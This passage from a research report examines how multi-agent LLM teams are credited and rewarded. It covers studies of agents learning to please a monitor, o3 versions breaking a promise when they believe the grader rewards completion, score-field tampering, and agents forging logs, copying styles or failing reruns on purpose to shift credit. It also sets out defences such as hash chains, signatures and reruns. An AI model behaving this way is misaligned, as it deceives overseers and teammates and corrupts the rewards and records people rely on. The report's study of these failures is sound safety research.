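Another possibility is that the team with counterfactual credit learned less. Suppose that an attempt has an advantage of 1 and a reward of 0.75, and that the reward would be 0.70 if one agent's contribution were resampled. If the training worked as Park describes, that agent's update has a weight of 0.75 under shared reward and 0.05 under counterfactual credit. A team with smaller updates would have less opportunity to learn how to please the monitor. Multiplying the advantage by the counterfactual credit also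 has a side effect. If an agent makes an already poor attempt worse, both are negative, so their product is positive and training reinforces what the agent did.

The training results count against this second explanation. On the training problems, the true pass rate rose by 13 percentage points under counterfactual credit, almost as much as the 15 points under shared reward, so the team was learning. None of the teams improved on the new problems between steps 120 and 240. Repeating the shared-reward runs with smaller updates would help distinguish the two explanations.

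### Did anyone free-ride?

Park tested for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the original, untrained model and measuring the change in the monitor's reward. In the three-agent teams, the reward changed by no more than 0.03, so Park concludes there was little free-riding. The paper's text and table give opposite directions for the change in the shared-reward team, but the change is small either way.

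This is weak evidence either way. If replacing a trained agent makes no difference, the agent may have been contributing little, or its teammates may have made up for the loss. The test also used the monitor's reward, which Park had already shown to be a poor guide to whether the program worked. The result does suggest that no team depended on a single agent to get high rewards from the monitor.

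Park also trained a simple text classifier to predict from the chat whether an attempt would have a high or low gap. It was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Park calls this a probe for collusion, but it was most accurate for the single agent, which had no other agent to collude with. The classifier more likely learned which phrases the monitor rates highly.

The copying that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured in a trained pair is stronger evidence of free-riding. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) gives a reason to expect more free-riding. A common way of training a single model marks every step of a successful solution as valid. If training treats all the messages from a successful team of a planner, a database agent and an analyst the same way, an agent that sent only irrelevant messages gets the same approval as the others. This conclusion comes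 from reasoning about the training method rather than from a measurement.

Rewarding marginal contribution should discourage such coasting. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work in a fixed order, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. Its evaluator can compare the final output with a known answer, which makes the reward much harder to inflate through persuasion than one based on the opinion of Park's monitor.

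### How much weight Park's result can bear

The experiment used one pair of models, both small by 2026 standards, on one kind of task. A stronger monitor might be harder to fool under any of the rules, or stronger agents might learn to game counterfactual credit too. With only fifty test problems, each one moves the pass rate by two percentage points. Park also gives a good reason for caution. A difference between teams that thought they had privacy and teams that knew of the monitor looked clear after 120 steps, but it did not hold up after 240 steps with more runs.

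The gap also measures how much the monitor over-rewarded the whole team, not whether one agent took credit for another's work, hid a contribution or shifted blame. The condition with individual grades is close to the training that the Cooperative AI Foundation warned about, in which each agent's reward depends on its apparent contribution. Even there, Park didn't count false claims in the agents' messages. The project supports only the conclusion that the credit rule can affect how much a team learns to please its judge instead of doing the task.

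### A habit can spread even when the judge is right

Training can also spread a habit that the judge ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, the equation says that in one training step

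change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the factor by which the training step changes the output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The full equation has a second term for traits inside the model, whose measurement can shift as the model changes.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's reports exaggerate its role, and a training step makes those reports 7% more likely and all others 3% less likely. The share of exaggerated reports rises to 0.30 × 1.07 = 32.1%. The increase, 0.021, is the covariance between whether a report exaggerates and the factor by which its probability changes. The share rises regardless of why those reports became more likely. For example, the judge may be rewarding only good work, and the agent may exaggerate most when its work is good.

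Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the model followed nearly every wrong hint in a separate test after training.

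The judge had assessed the work accurately, and following the hint was a better strategy than guessing among four options. Training with an accurate judge can therefore still produce a bad habit, so developers need to track the habit as well as check the reward, for example by comparing agents' reports with their logs throughout training.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model that cares about reward itself, and not only about the habits that earned it, is more worrying because it could adapt to a new credit rule as soon as it learned about it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for this concern with reward in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the versions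 the public used.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that isn't influenced by what the grader rewards should behave much the same whichever documents it was trained on, or do what the leadership prefers.

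In an earlier version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed it rewards honesty. In a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as whether to use double quotation marks.

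The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. Documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little, and most of the difference came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The comparison of promise-breaking rates also covers only two points in the run. Still, the late version became honest mainly when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

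The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in many ways, including its training tasks, so each result could be right for its own model.

Theory suggests that different kinds of training will have different effects. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader's preferences earns reward in many environments, while most narrower habits earn it in only a few. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can be very rare at first and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more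 general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test whether credit-claiming spreads because the judge rewards it directly or because it accompanies good work.

None of these studies gave the models a record of contributions. Their results still make it more plausible that a heavily trained agent would exploit such a record if it believed the record determined its reward. They don't show how it would do so, or whether ordinary safety training would prevent it.

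### Can agents learn to change their own score?

The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which put language models in four training environments that each contained a shortcut. Some models learned to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, and others learned to manipulate a score field left exposed in the environment. In some cases, normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

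Changing a score cheats whoever relies on it, but changing an attribution record can also take credit from a teammate, who might notice and object. There seems to be no published experiment in which several agents could edit a log of their contributions and the log determined each agent's reward. A good experiment would train two groups of agents on the same tasks with the same editable log, but let the log affect rewards in only one group. If false entries became more common in that group alone, the credit rule would be the likely cause.

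## How can a record show reliably which agent did what?

A captured record is hard to forge only if the system stores it where the agent can't alter it. Someone also has to work out which accounts share an owner. Even an accurate list of actions doesn't show whose work led to the result.

### From the request to the merged code

Suppose a customer asks for the repair, and a lead agent assigns the work to A, B and C. The agents submit their code in a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

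| Step | What the record contains | Who writes it | What could be false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, account and time | The platform | Someone else may be using the account |
| Assignment | Messages from the lead agent to A, B and C | The harness | Any messages outside the harness |
| Fix | A's commands and changes to files | The harness | Where A got the idea |
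| Tests | B's commands and the results | The test server | Whether the tests check anything important |
| Commit | Author, date and description | The agent | All three, because Git accepts free text |
| Review | Comments and an approval | The reviewer | The reviewer may not have read the code, or may share an owner with C |
| Merge | The final files, the time and the account that merged them | The code-hosting site | Separate contributions, if the site combines the commits into one |
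| Report | A summary of who did what | The lead agent | Anything |

The agents write the commit details and the report themselves, and perhaps the review too. These are the shortest and most readable parts of the record, so a reward system built in a hurry will probably rely on them.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness already turns an agent's text into actions, so it can also log each action. It should write the log entry before it acts, because if it acted first, a crash could leave an action with no entry.

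Separate write permissions let the harness, but not the agent, add entries to the log. An agent that can run commands on the log's machine may find a way around the permissions, so the log belongs on a different machine. Append-only storage also protects existing entries, because it accepts new ones but has no command to change or delete old ones.

This kind of log is good evidence that a particular agent's session issued a particular command. It offers little protection against whoever runs the storage, who may be the agent's own vendor.

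### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain can expose changes to a log even when the log's owner makes them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. In a chain, the system calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so each hash also depends on every earlier entry.

In this toy version, each entry has a number, and its hash is the remainder after dividing (7 × the previous hash + the entry's number) by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. In the last column, someone has changed the first entry to credit C with the fix, which changes its number from 12 to 13.

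| Entry | Number | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes the fix | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 13 |
| B adds tests | 35 | 7 × 12 + 35 = 119 | 22 | 29 |
| C reformats files | 58 | 7 × 22 + 58 = 212 | 18 | 67 |

If the customer kept the final hash, 18, the log's owner can't pass off a chain that ends in 67. With this toy function, the owner can easily get around the check by also lowering the second number from 35 to 28, which brings the later hashes back to 22 and 18. Nobody has found a practical way to do this with a real function such as SHA-256.

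The customer's note is essential because an owner who controls every copy of the chain can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. The owner should therefore regularly send the latest hash to outsiders, who should compare what they receive in case the owner keeps two versions. The chain then proves that the entries haven't changed since the outsiders got the hash, but not that they were true to begin with or that the owner logged everything.

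### What a signature proves

A signer creates a digital signature by applying a private key to some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that a person or program used the private key on exactly that data. It doesn't show who controlled the key, who had the idea or whether the work was useful.

A valid signature alone doesn't prove who wrote a fix, because C can copy A's fix and sign it with C's own key. It doesn't prove who was first either, since the signer can put any date on the work. A could protect itself by sending a hash of the file to an outsider before sharing it, which would prove that the file existed by then. The captured log may also show that C opened A's file before submitting the same code.

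Anyone who steals a key can sign as its owner. Tokens, the digital passes that give software access to other systems, carry a similar risk. In September, the US standards institute NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

### Which accounts belong together?

None of these tools prevents false-name splits, because an accurate log of two accounts doesn't show that they share an owner. Copies and sub-agents make the problem worse. A lead agent can start 50 sub-agents for two minutes each, and if each one's record disappears with it, a bad result damages nobody's reputation. Methods that calculate credit for groups of identities work only if someone can group the identities correctly.

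An agent therefore needs an identity with several layers: the session, the model and its version, the account that runs it, and the legal owner. Finding a fault requires knowing the session, training requires knowing the model, and payment requires knowing the owner. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for a single task. A layered identity can do both, because a temporary session can be linked to a lasting owner.

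Cryptography can show that the same key signed two pieces of work, but it can't show that two keys have different owners, since anyone can create a second key. Telling owners apart requires something harder to duplicate, such as a verified company registration, a bank account or a deposit. Even these have limits, because one person can own several companies.

### The state of standards in late 2026

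The NIST draft considers adapting existing standards. OAuth lets a person authorise software to act for them without handing over a password, SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems. These tools mainly control access, so they can help establish whether an agent may open a file and who authorised it, but that does not establish whether two sellers are really the same seller.

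Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. But they limit the proposed project to agents inside organisations. For now, they leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the most likely to use false names in an open market.

Progress has been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listed for 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned and reported that the draft had received more than 600 formal responses. NIST had published a set of design principles two weeks earlier (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

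The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the subject in several groups at its latest meeting, in San Francisco. These included an exploratory session on tracing how agents delegate work and interact (Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The OAuth working group discussed proposals that are at different stages, and its discussion doesn't make them standards (Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

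At least half a dozen other bodies are working on parts of the problem, with less duplication than one might expect, according to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes one proposal, a "Know Your Agent" framework called KYA-OS. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government doesn't have a unified system across its own agencies either (PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026)). A buyer who wants to know whether two agents share an owner can't yet rely on any common standard.

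### Attributed commits

Some software projects have changed how they record AI help. The Linux kernel project uses an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and model. It bans AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. This separates help from responsibility, but the "Assisted-by" line is still free text.

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a stricter format with three kinds of line. "Acted-By" names a person or organisation with a private key, "Executed-By" names a bot with limited authority from that person, and "Drafted-With" names an AI model, which has no key and can't sign. Software that reads the commit must reject a model's name in the "Acted-By" line. Anyone can find the person's public key through the domain name system, the directory computers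 use to look up web addresses.

The proposal would make it hard to impersonate a person who signs, but it is less useful for dividing credit. It allows only one bot per commit, so if a site combines the work of A, B and C into a single commit, at most one of them can be listed as the bot responsible. It allows any number of models, but their order has no meaning.

The signature covers only a hash of the project's files. Morrison chose this so that attribution would survive when developers rearrange a project's history, which changes Git's ordinary commit hashes. Anyone can therefore change the lines naming the bot or the model without invalidating the signature. The signature also stops matching if the rearranged commit includes someone else's changes, because the hash covers every file in the project.

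Morrison's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF. It isn't a standard, and its expiry date was 19 November 2026.

Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* recommends copying the "Assisted-by" lines into a signed record of the build, the process that turns code into a finished program. The signature ties that record to a particular automated process and commit, and nobody can fake that link by editing a commit message. However, the lines themselves still come from the commit message, so the signed record could contain a false statement.

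### Recognising an agent by its style

When the record is missing or doubtful, the work itself may contain evidence of which agent produced it. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and the number of files changed. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

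F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 97.2% is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex accounted for 65% of them. For Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests, precision was 82% and recall was 57%, for an F1 of 67%. If all five agents counted equally, the average would be about 89%.

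The labels for Claude Code's pull requests were also a problem, because they relied entirely on a line that the agent adds to its commits, crediting Claude as co-author. A classifier that picks up traces of this line is partly rediscovering the label. In a follow-up paper, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) removed such lines, links to the tools and mentions of their names before training a new classifier on the same pull requests.

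| Test | All agents, weighted F1 | Claude Code F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 97.2% | 67% |
| AgenTag, text and behaviour, markers removed | 95.7% | 56% |
| AgenTag, text only, markers included | 97.3% | 72% |
| AgenTag, text only, markers removed | 94.7% | 45% |
| Same, trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones | 93.3% | 43% |

The two middle rows for text alone are the fairest test of how much the markers matter. Removing the markers hardly affected the overall score but cut Claude Code's from 72% to 45%. Codex and GitHub Copilot each lost less than two points, so their ordinary habits are enough to identify them.

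The follow-up also found that Codex writes short commit messages, correcting the first study's finding that they were unusually detailed. Other agents' messages had looked longer because the markers take up lines of their own. Without the markers, the share of Devin's commit messages with more than one line fell from 84% to 28%.

Nearly all the useful evidence is in how agents describe their work. In a more balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages gave an F1 of 89%, compared with 59% for code. Descriptions are easy to imitate, because a language model can be instructed to write them in any style. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests start with a commit called "Initial plan", which any other agent could copy to shift blame onto Copilot. Ghaleb notes that a project's instruction file could change an agent's style, but did not test how well deliberate imitation works.

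Style would not settle many disputes over credit anyway, because it identifies a product, such as Codex, but gives little evidence of which of three Codex agents wrote the fix or who owned it. It is more useful for detecting undisclosed AI work. At least 5% of the pull requests that the dataset labelled as human contained explicit signs of AI help.

### Traces hidden in the text

A developer can also plan ahead by marking each agent's output. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs are gone. Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others as the agent writes. The favoured words depend on the preceding text, so readers don't notice a pattern.

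An auditor who has all the keys scores the text under each one, looking at 64 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Where the best-matching key changes, the auditor infers that a different agent took over.

The method needs a reasonable amount of text. In a simplified version, an agent's key marks half of all words as favoured, and the agent picks those words 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 64-word text would then contain about 38 favoured words instead of 32, a difference of only 1.6 standard deviations. A 640-word text would contain about 384 instead of 320, a difference of about five standard deviations. A short but crucial remark may therefore be impossible to attribute.

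In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models without access to any hidden signal identified the right agent for less than a third of tokens. Two older text-marking methods, adapted to this task, reached about 74% to 84%, so the improvement over them was modest in some settings.

Nian and colleagues then used the recovered names to find out which agent had caused a team's failure. With the names removed from the logs, standard methods identified the right agent at most 4% of the time. The hidden traces raised this to 22% to 24%, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. An auditor using the traces would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

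The method assumes that agents cooperate and are honest. Nian and colleagues exclude deliberate forgery and attempts to remove the signal, both of which an agent competing for credit might try. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points, and so did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text.

Rewriting is a particular problem for credit because if A rephrases B's analysis, the new text carries A's signal, and the trace identifies A even though B did the thinking. The tests also used conversations rather than code, which would probably be harder to mark because often only one next word is correct.

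### Privacy, storage and false certainty

A complete log can contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. It also reveals information about the people the agents work for, and Flanagan raises the same concern about agent identifiers. Append-only storage makes this worse, because customers may have a right to have their data deleted. One solution is to keep only hashes of the messages in the permanent chain and store the messages separately, where the owner can delete them. The chain stays intact after a deletion, but nobody can check what the deleted messages contained.

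Storage is a smaller problem for one job than for a large platform. If each step takes 20 kilobytes, a run of 1,500 steps takes 30 megabytes, and a million such runs take 30 terabytes. Much of that data is repeated because agents often read the same files, so a system can save space by storing each file once and referring to it by its hash. Deleting old logs also saves money, but they may be needed to settle disputes over credit that arise months after the work.

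The more serious problem may be false certainty, because a buyer who sees only a name and a precise percentage might not think to question them. In Ghaleb's first study, 18% of the pull requests that the classifier attributed to Claude Code came from another agent. If a buyer divided $100 according to the traces that Nian and colleagues recovered, errors in 13% to 18% of the text could send as much as $13 to $18 to the wrong agents, though some errors would cancel out.

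### What a perfect log leaves open

Suppose the log of the repair is complete and correct, and everyone knows who owns each agent. The log shows that A wrote 40 lines, B wrote six tests and two more lines, and C changed the spacing of 900 lines, but not whether the program would have worked without B's two lines. To find out, someone has to remove those two lines and run the program again.

Ideas are harder to value than lines of code. If agent B suggested that the fault might be in the date format and agent A then fixed it, the log shows that A received the suggestion, but not whether A would have found the fault without it. Rerunning the job several times without the suggestion would give an estimate of how likely that was. But the reruns would measure only whether the program passed its tests, and the customer may also care whether the next programmer can understand the fix.

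## How should an agent's reward depend on the record?

Suppose the finished repair is worth $120. Agent A alone would produce a partial fix worth $60, while A and B together would produce the full repair. B alone would produce nothing, and C's reformatting adds no value to any team's work. A made three commits, B one and C six. When a manager asks for their shares of the work, A claims 70%, B 40% and C 50%, and the manager scales these claims down to total 100%.

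| Rule | A | B | C | Total | B's total under two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Commit counts | 36 | 12 | 72 | 120 | 21.8 |
| Scaled self-claims | 52.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 120 | 48 |
| Shapley value | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| Counterfactual credit | 120 | 60 | 0 | 180 | 120 |

The Shapley value gives A $90, the average of the $60 it adds if it joins before B and the $120 it adds if it joins after. B adds either nothing or $60, so it gets $30. Counterfactual credit gives A the full $120, since nothing works without A. It also gives B the $60 that would be lost without B, so the customer would owe $180 for a $120 repair.

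In the last column, B splits its work between two names, both of which are needed. Each name makes one commit and claims 40%. Under the Shapley value, B's extra $10 comes from A. Under counterfactual credit, B's extra $60 comes from the customer, whose bill rises to $240. Treating the two names as one party restores B's original $30 and $60, respectively.

Under equal shares, an agent gains nothing by boasting or padding its commits, but C earns as much as A, and any agent can earn more by registering a spare name. Commit counts are easy to record automatically, but C earns $112.50 if it splits its six commits into 60. Self-claims require no log, but C can raise its pay to $57 by claiming 100%. The Shapley value and counterfactual credit give C nothing however much it commits or boasts, but they reward splits like B's.

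### Rerunning the job without an agent

Calculating the Shapley value or counterfactual credit requires finding out what smaller teams would have achieved. A quick method is to delete one agent's files from the finished program and rerun the tests, but agents can exploit this in at least two ways.

C can submit a copy of A's fix. The program then works without A's files, so A's counterfactual credit drops from $120 to zero, and the Shapley value gives all three agents $40. B can instead edit A's fix so that it no longer runs without one of B's files. A and B then both look essential, and B's Shapley value doubles to $60 even though the repair is no better.

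*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes a slower method that stops both tricks. It leaves one agent out and reruns the job from that agent's first action, letting the other agents continue from there. C has nothing to copy if A is left out, and A's original fix still runs if B is left out. The paper argues that duplicating or sabotaging a teammate's work doesn't benefit an agent under the Shapley value, but in these two cases that is true only if someone reruns the job.

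A rerun can still be unfair if C runs on the same model as A. When A is missing, C may write the fix itself, which cuts A's Shapley value from $90 to $40 even though A did the work. The payer should decide in advance whether other agents may take over a missing agent's job. Reruns that allow this are useful for deciding how many agents to hire, but they are a poor basis for paying the agents that did the work.

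### Does anyone need individual credit?

If one company owns all three agents, it may not need to divide the reward among them. Agents have no reason to manipulate a record that affects nothing, whereas Italian scientists cited themselves more once citations counted towards promotion. Unlike a university, which must choose whom to promote, the company can keep or replace the whole team.

The company may not need a team of agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that, on randomly chosen programming tasks, parallel sub-agents raised scores slightly at several times the cost. They helped much more on some hard tasks. On one, which was to rebuild a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only two points.

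The main risk of a shared reward is free-riding. Zhang and colleagues studied a pair of agents in which the reasoning agent often copied its partner, and the pair's score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 after training. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6. The researchers' own method reached 78.4. It removes the bias towards short conversations, rewards steps that influence later ones, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding bad work and restarting when that helps.

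Individual credit doesn't always improve on a shared reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus what the Solver achieves alone. On the main maths test, this beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models. On a set of contest problems, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

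A shared reward is a sensible default for agents with one owner. The equivalent in science is full counting, where every author gets full credit for a paper, so authors lose no credit by adding someone who didn't contribute (gift authorship). Unlike a journal, a developer can test for free-riding by running the team without the suspected agent and seeing whether the result gets worse.

### What a rerun costs

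eBay learned what its advertisements were worth by switching some of them off. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the same idea to a team in which a planner hands tasks to workers. Its method, SHARP, hides one worker's output and has the planner answer again. The worker gets a credit of 1 if its output made the difference between a wrong answer and a right one, −1 if it spoiled a right answer, and 0 otherwise. Despite the "Shapley" in SHARP's full name, this is counterfactual credit.

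One question was what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the largest group, the Ashkenazi. The planner gave the correct answer, 92%, when it had a worker's search results, but guessed 85% without them, so the worker earned full credit.

The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP adds these credits to a reward for the team's answer and a small reward for valid tool calls. The trained team averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival. Calculating credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

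Even after training, only 13% of workers were useful by this measure and 4% were harmful. The other 83% made no difference to whether the answer was right. A contract that rewarded only counterfactual credit would give these workers nothing, including those that sensibly double-checked an answer that turned out to be correct.

Agents may also notice the test. In the 1931 example, the planner wrote in its reasoning that the tool's response "was masked". A planner that recognised a rerun could raise its own credit by failing on purpose, which would make its worker look essential. SHARP trains only on the real runs, so it would not directly teach this trick, but an owner paid by the same formula would have a reason to teach it. eBay's customers, by contrast, had no reason to shop differently to make the advertisements look good.

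Chen and colleagues replace a message with another that the same agent might have written, instead of blanking it. They show that deleting a message can bias the credit in a way that more reruns don't fix, because later agents read something they would never normally see. Their method, C3, tries several alternatives and reruns the rest of the job from each. With four reruns per alternative, its ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 reruns. Two 16-rerun rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so using four reruns was nearly as good.

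That may be accurate enough for training, which averages over many jobs, but not for paying for one. With n alternative messages and c reruns of each, Chen and colleagues' formula for the variance of one message's estimated credit is

σ² × n / [c × (n − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the result from one rerun to the next. If the job succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. Four alternatives with four reruns each then give a standard error of 0.29, on a scale where success is worth 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 500 reruns.

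The exact Shapley value also requires a result for every possible team. Three agents can form eight teams, counting the empty one, and ten agents can form 1,024. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* suggests sampling some of the orders in which agents could join, which requires fewer team results but adds noise.

### Estimating contributions from a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, assign credit without reruns. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back through the messages and works out which groups of agents were enough to produce it. A formula then turns these groups into Shapley values. If one agent finds the key evidence, another writes the answer from it and a third only rewords the evidence, the first two split the credit and the third gets nothing.

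In 50 medical cases, the method ranked agents much as the exact Shapley value did, with a correlation of 0.814. The correlation was 0.575 for removing one agent at a time and 0.479 for a judge that rated the whole run. The method needed about 14 model calls per case, compared with 96 for the exact calculation. But these cases favoured the method because the three agents wrote their messages independently.

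The method assumes that the model can identify where each idea came from. C might reword A's analysis well enough to pass it off as original, much as someone reworded real preprints to create fake ones on SSRN. Agents can also learn to paraphrase during training. In a word-description task in *AgentJet* (2026), they imitated one another because the reward didn't penalise paraphrasing. With a corrected reward, the score rose from about −0.10 to 0.90 over roughly 90 training steps as the agents learned to write their own descriptions.

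Other systems carry credit forward from one job to the next. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start each agent with a default credibility, such as 0.5, and after each job multiply it by

1 + η × contribution × result

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and η controls how fast scores change. The contribution is estimated by a judge or with the Shapley value. Agents with more credibility have more influence on later answers. In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to mislead the team, and using the scores improved accuracy in nearly every setting. But simple majority voting did better on one set of maths problems, and replacing the judge with a weaker model cut accuracy by 54% in one case.

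This formula can favour agents that avoid responsibility. Suppose A's contribution is 0.75 on every job, η is 0.2, and jobs alternate between full success and complete failure. Each pair of jobs multiplies A's score by 1.15 × 0.85, or 0.9775, so the score falls from 0.50 to 0.40 after 20 jobs. C, which contributes nothing, stays at 0.50. An agent with a bad score can also return to 0.50 by registering under a new name.

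*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* also tests a method called SEPO, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings can change an agent's reward by at most 0.2. An agent gains little by overrating itself every time, because SEPO can compare its share of the credit with its average share across attempts at the same question. It could still gain by claiming more credit when it thought the answer was right and less when it thought the answer was wrong. SEPO scored about the same as a shared reward on the main maths test. The researchers warn that such ratings can be "noisy or exploitable".

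### Has anyone tested these methods against cheats?

None of these methods has faced agents trained or instructed to raise their own estimated contribution.

| Source | How it estimates contribution | Closest test to deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | Hides one worker's output and reruns the answer | None |
| *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* | Shapley value after a success, search for the first error after a failure | None, because the work is purely theoretical |
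| Chen and colleagues | Swaps one message and reruns what follows | None |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Judge or Shapley value, carried into later jobs | Agents told to give wrong answers, but not to raise their scores |
| Jiang and colleagues | Traces ideas through one run | Errors planted in agents' work |
| *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* | Removes the Thinker, or uses bounded ratings | None; adversarial teammates left to future work |

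Ebrahimi and colleagues hide contribution scores from the agents to prevent "strategic gaming". That may help against an agent that plans during a job. It wouldn't help if a developer trained agents on the scores, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the scores, even if the agents can't see them.

Park ran a small experiment that comes closer, but didn't look for agents taking credit from one another. Tests are lacking partly because the field is so new. Only six of the 69 papers on credit assignment for language models in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* were about multiple agents.

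### Ignoring self-reports and returned favours

An agent's statement about its own share should not affect its reward. This removes the direct gain from self-praise, just as excluding self-citations removes the direct gain from citing oneself. But self-citations are easy to spot, while an agent can praise itself under another name, so the payer has to exclude praise between all accounts that share an owner.

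Endorsements that agents exchange regularly should count for less too. In the simulated reputation system described earlier, a limit on returned favours helped remove the colluders' advantage, but newcomers were the honest agents most likely to be caught by mistake. Agents that exist for only one job are always newcomers, so it makes more sense to apply the limit to their owners.

Reports are still worth keeping. If A says that the key idea came from B, A is giving up credit, which makes the statement more believable if A and B have different owners and no history of favours. A report can also be the work itself. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), sub-agents report their research to a main agent, and training divides credit according to how much each report contributed. It is reasonable to reward an agent for the facts in its report, but not for its claims about its own importance.

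Agents with different owners may prefer to negotiate their rewards. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested agents discuss their contributions and bargain over how to redistribute the reward. Bargaining consists largely of self-reports, so it can't exclude them. But if the agents bargain before starting work, any of them can turn down a bad offer.

### Capping the reward for volume

If the customer pays by commit count but caps each agent at three paid commits, C's share drops from $72 to $51. That is still three times B's $17, and C can get around the cap by registering a second name. arXiv's cap on submissions has a similar weakness, since co-authors can take turns submitting. An agent can create a co-author more easily than a scientist can find another one, so a cap on agents should apply to each owner and each job.

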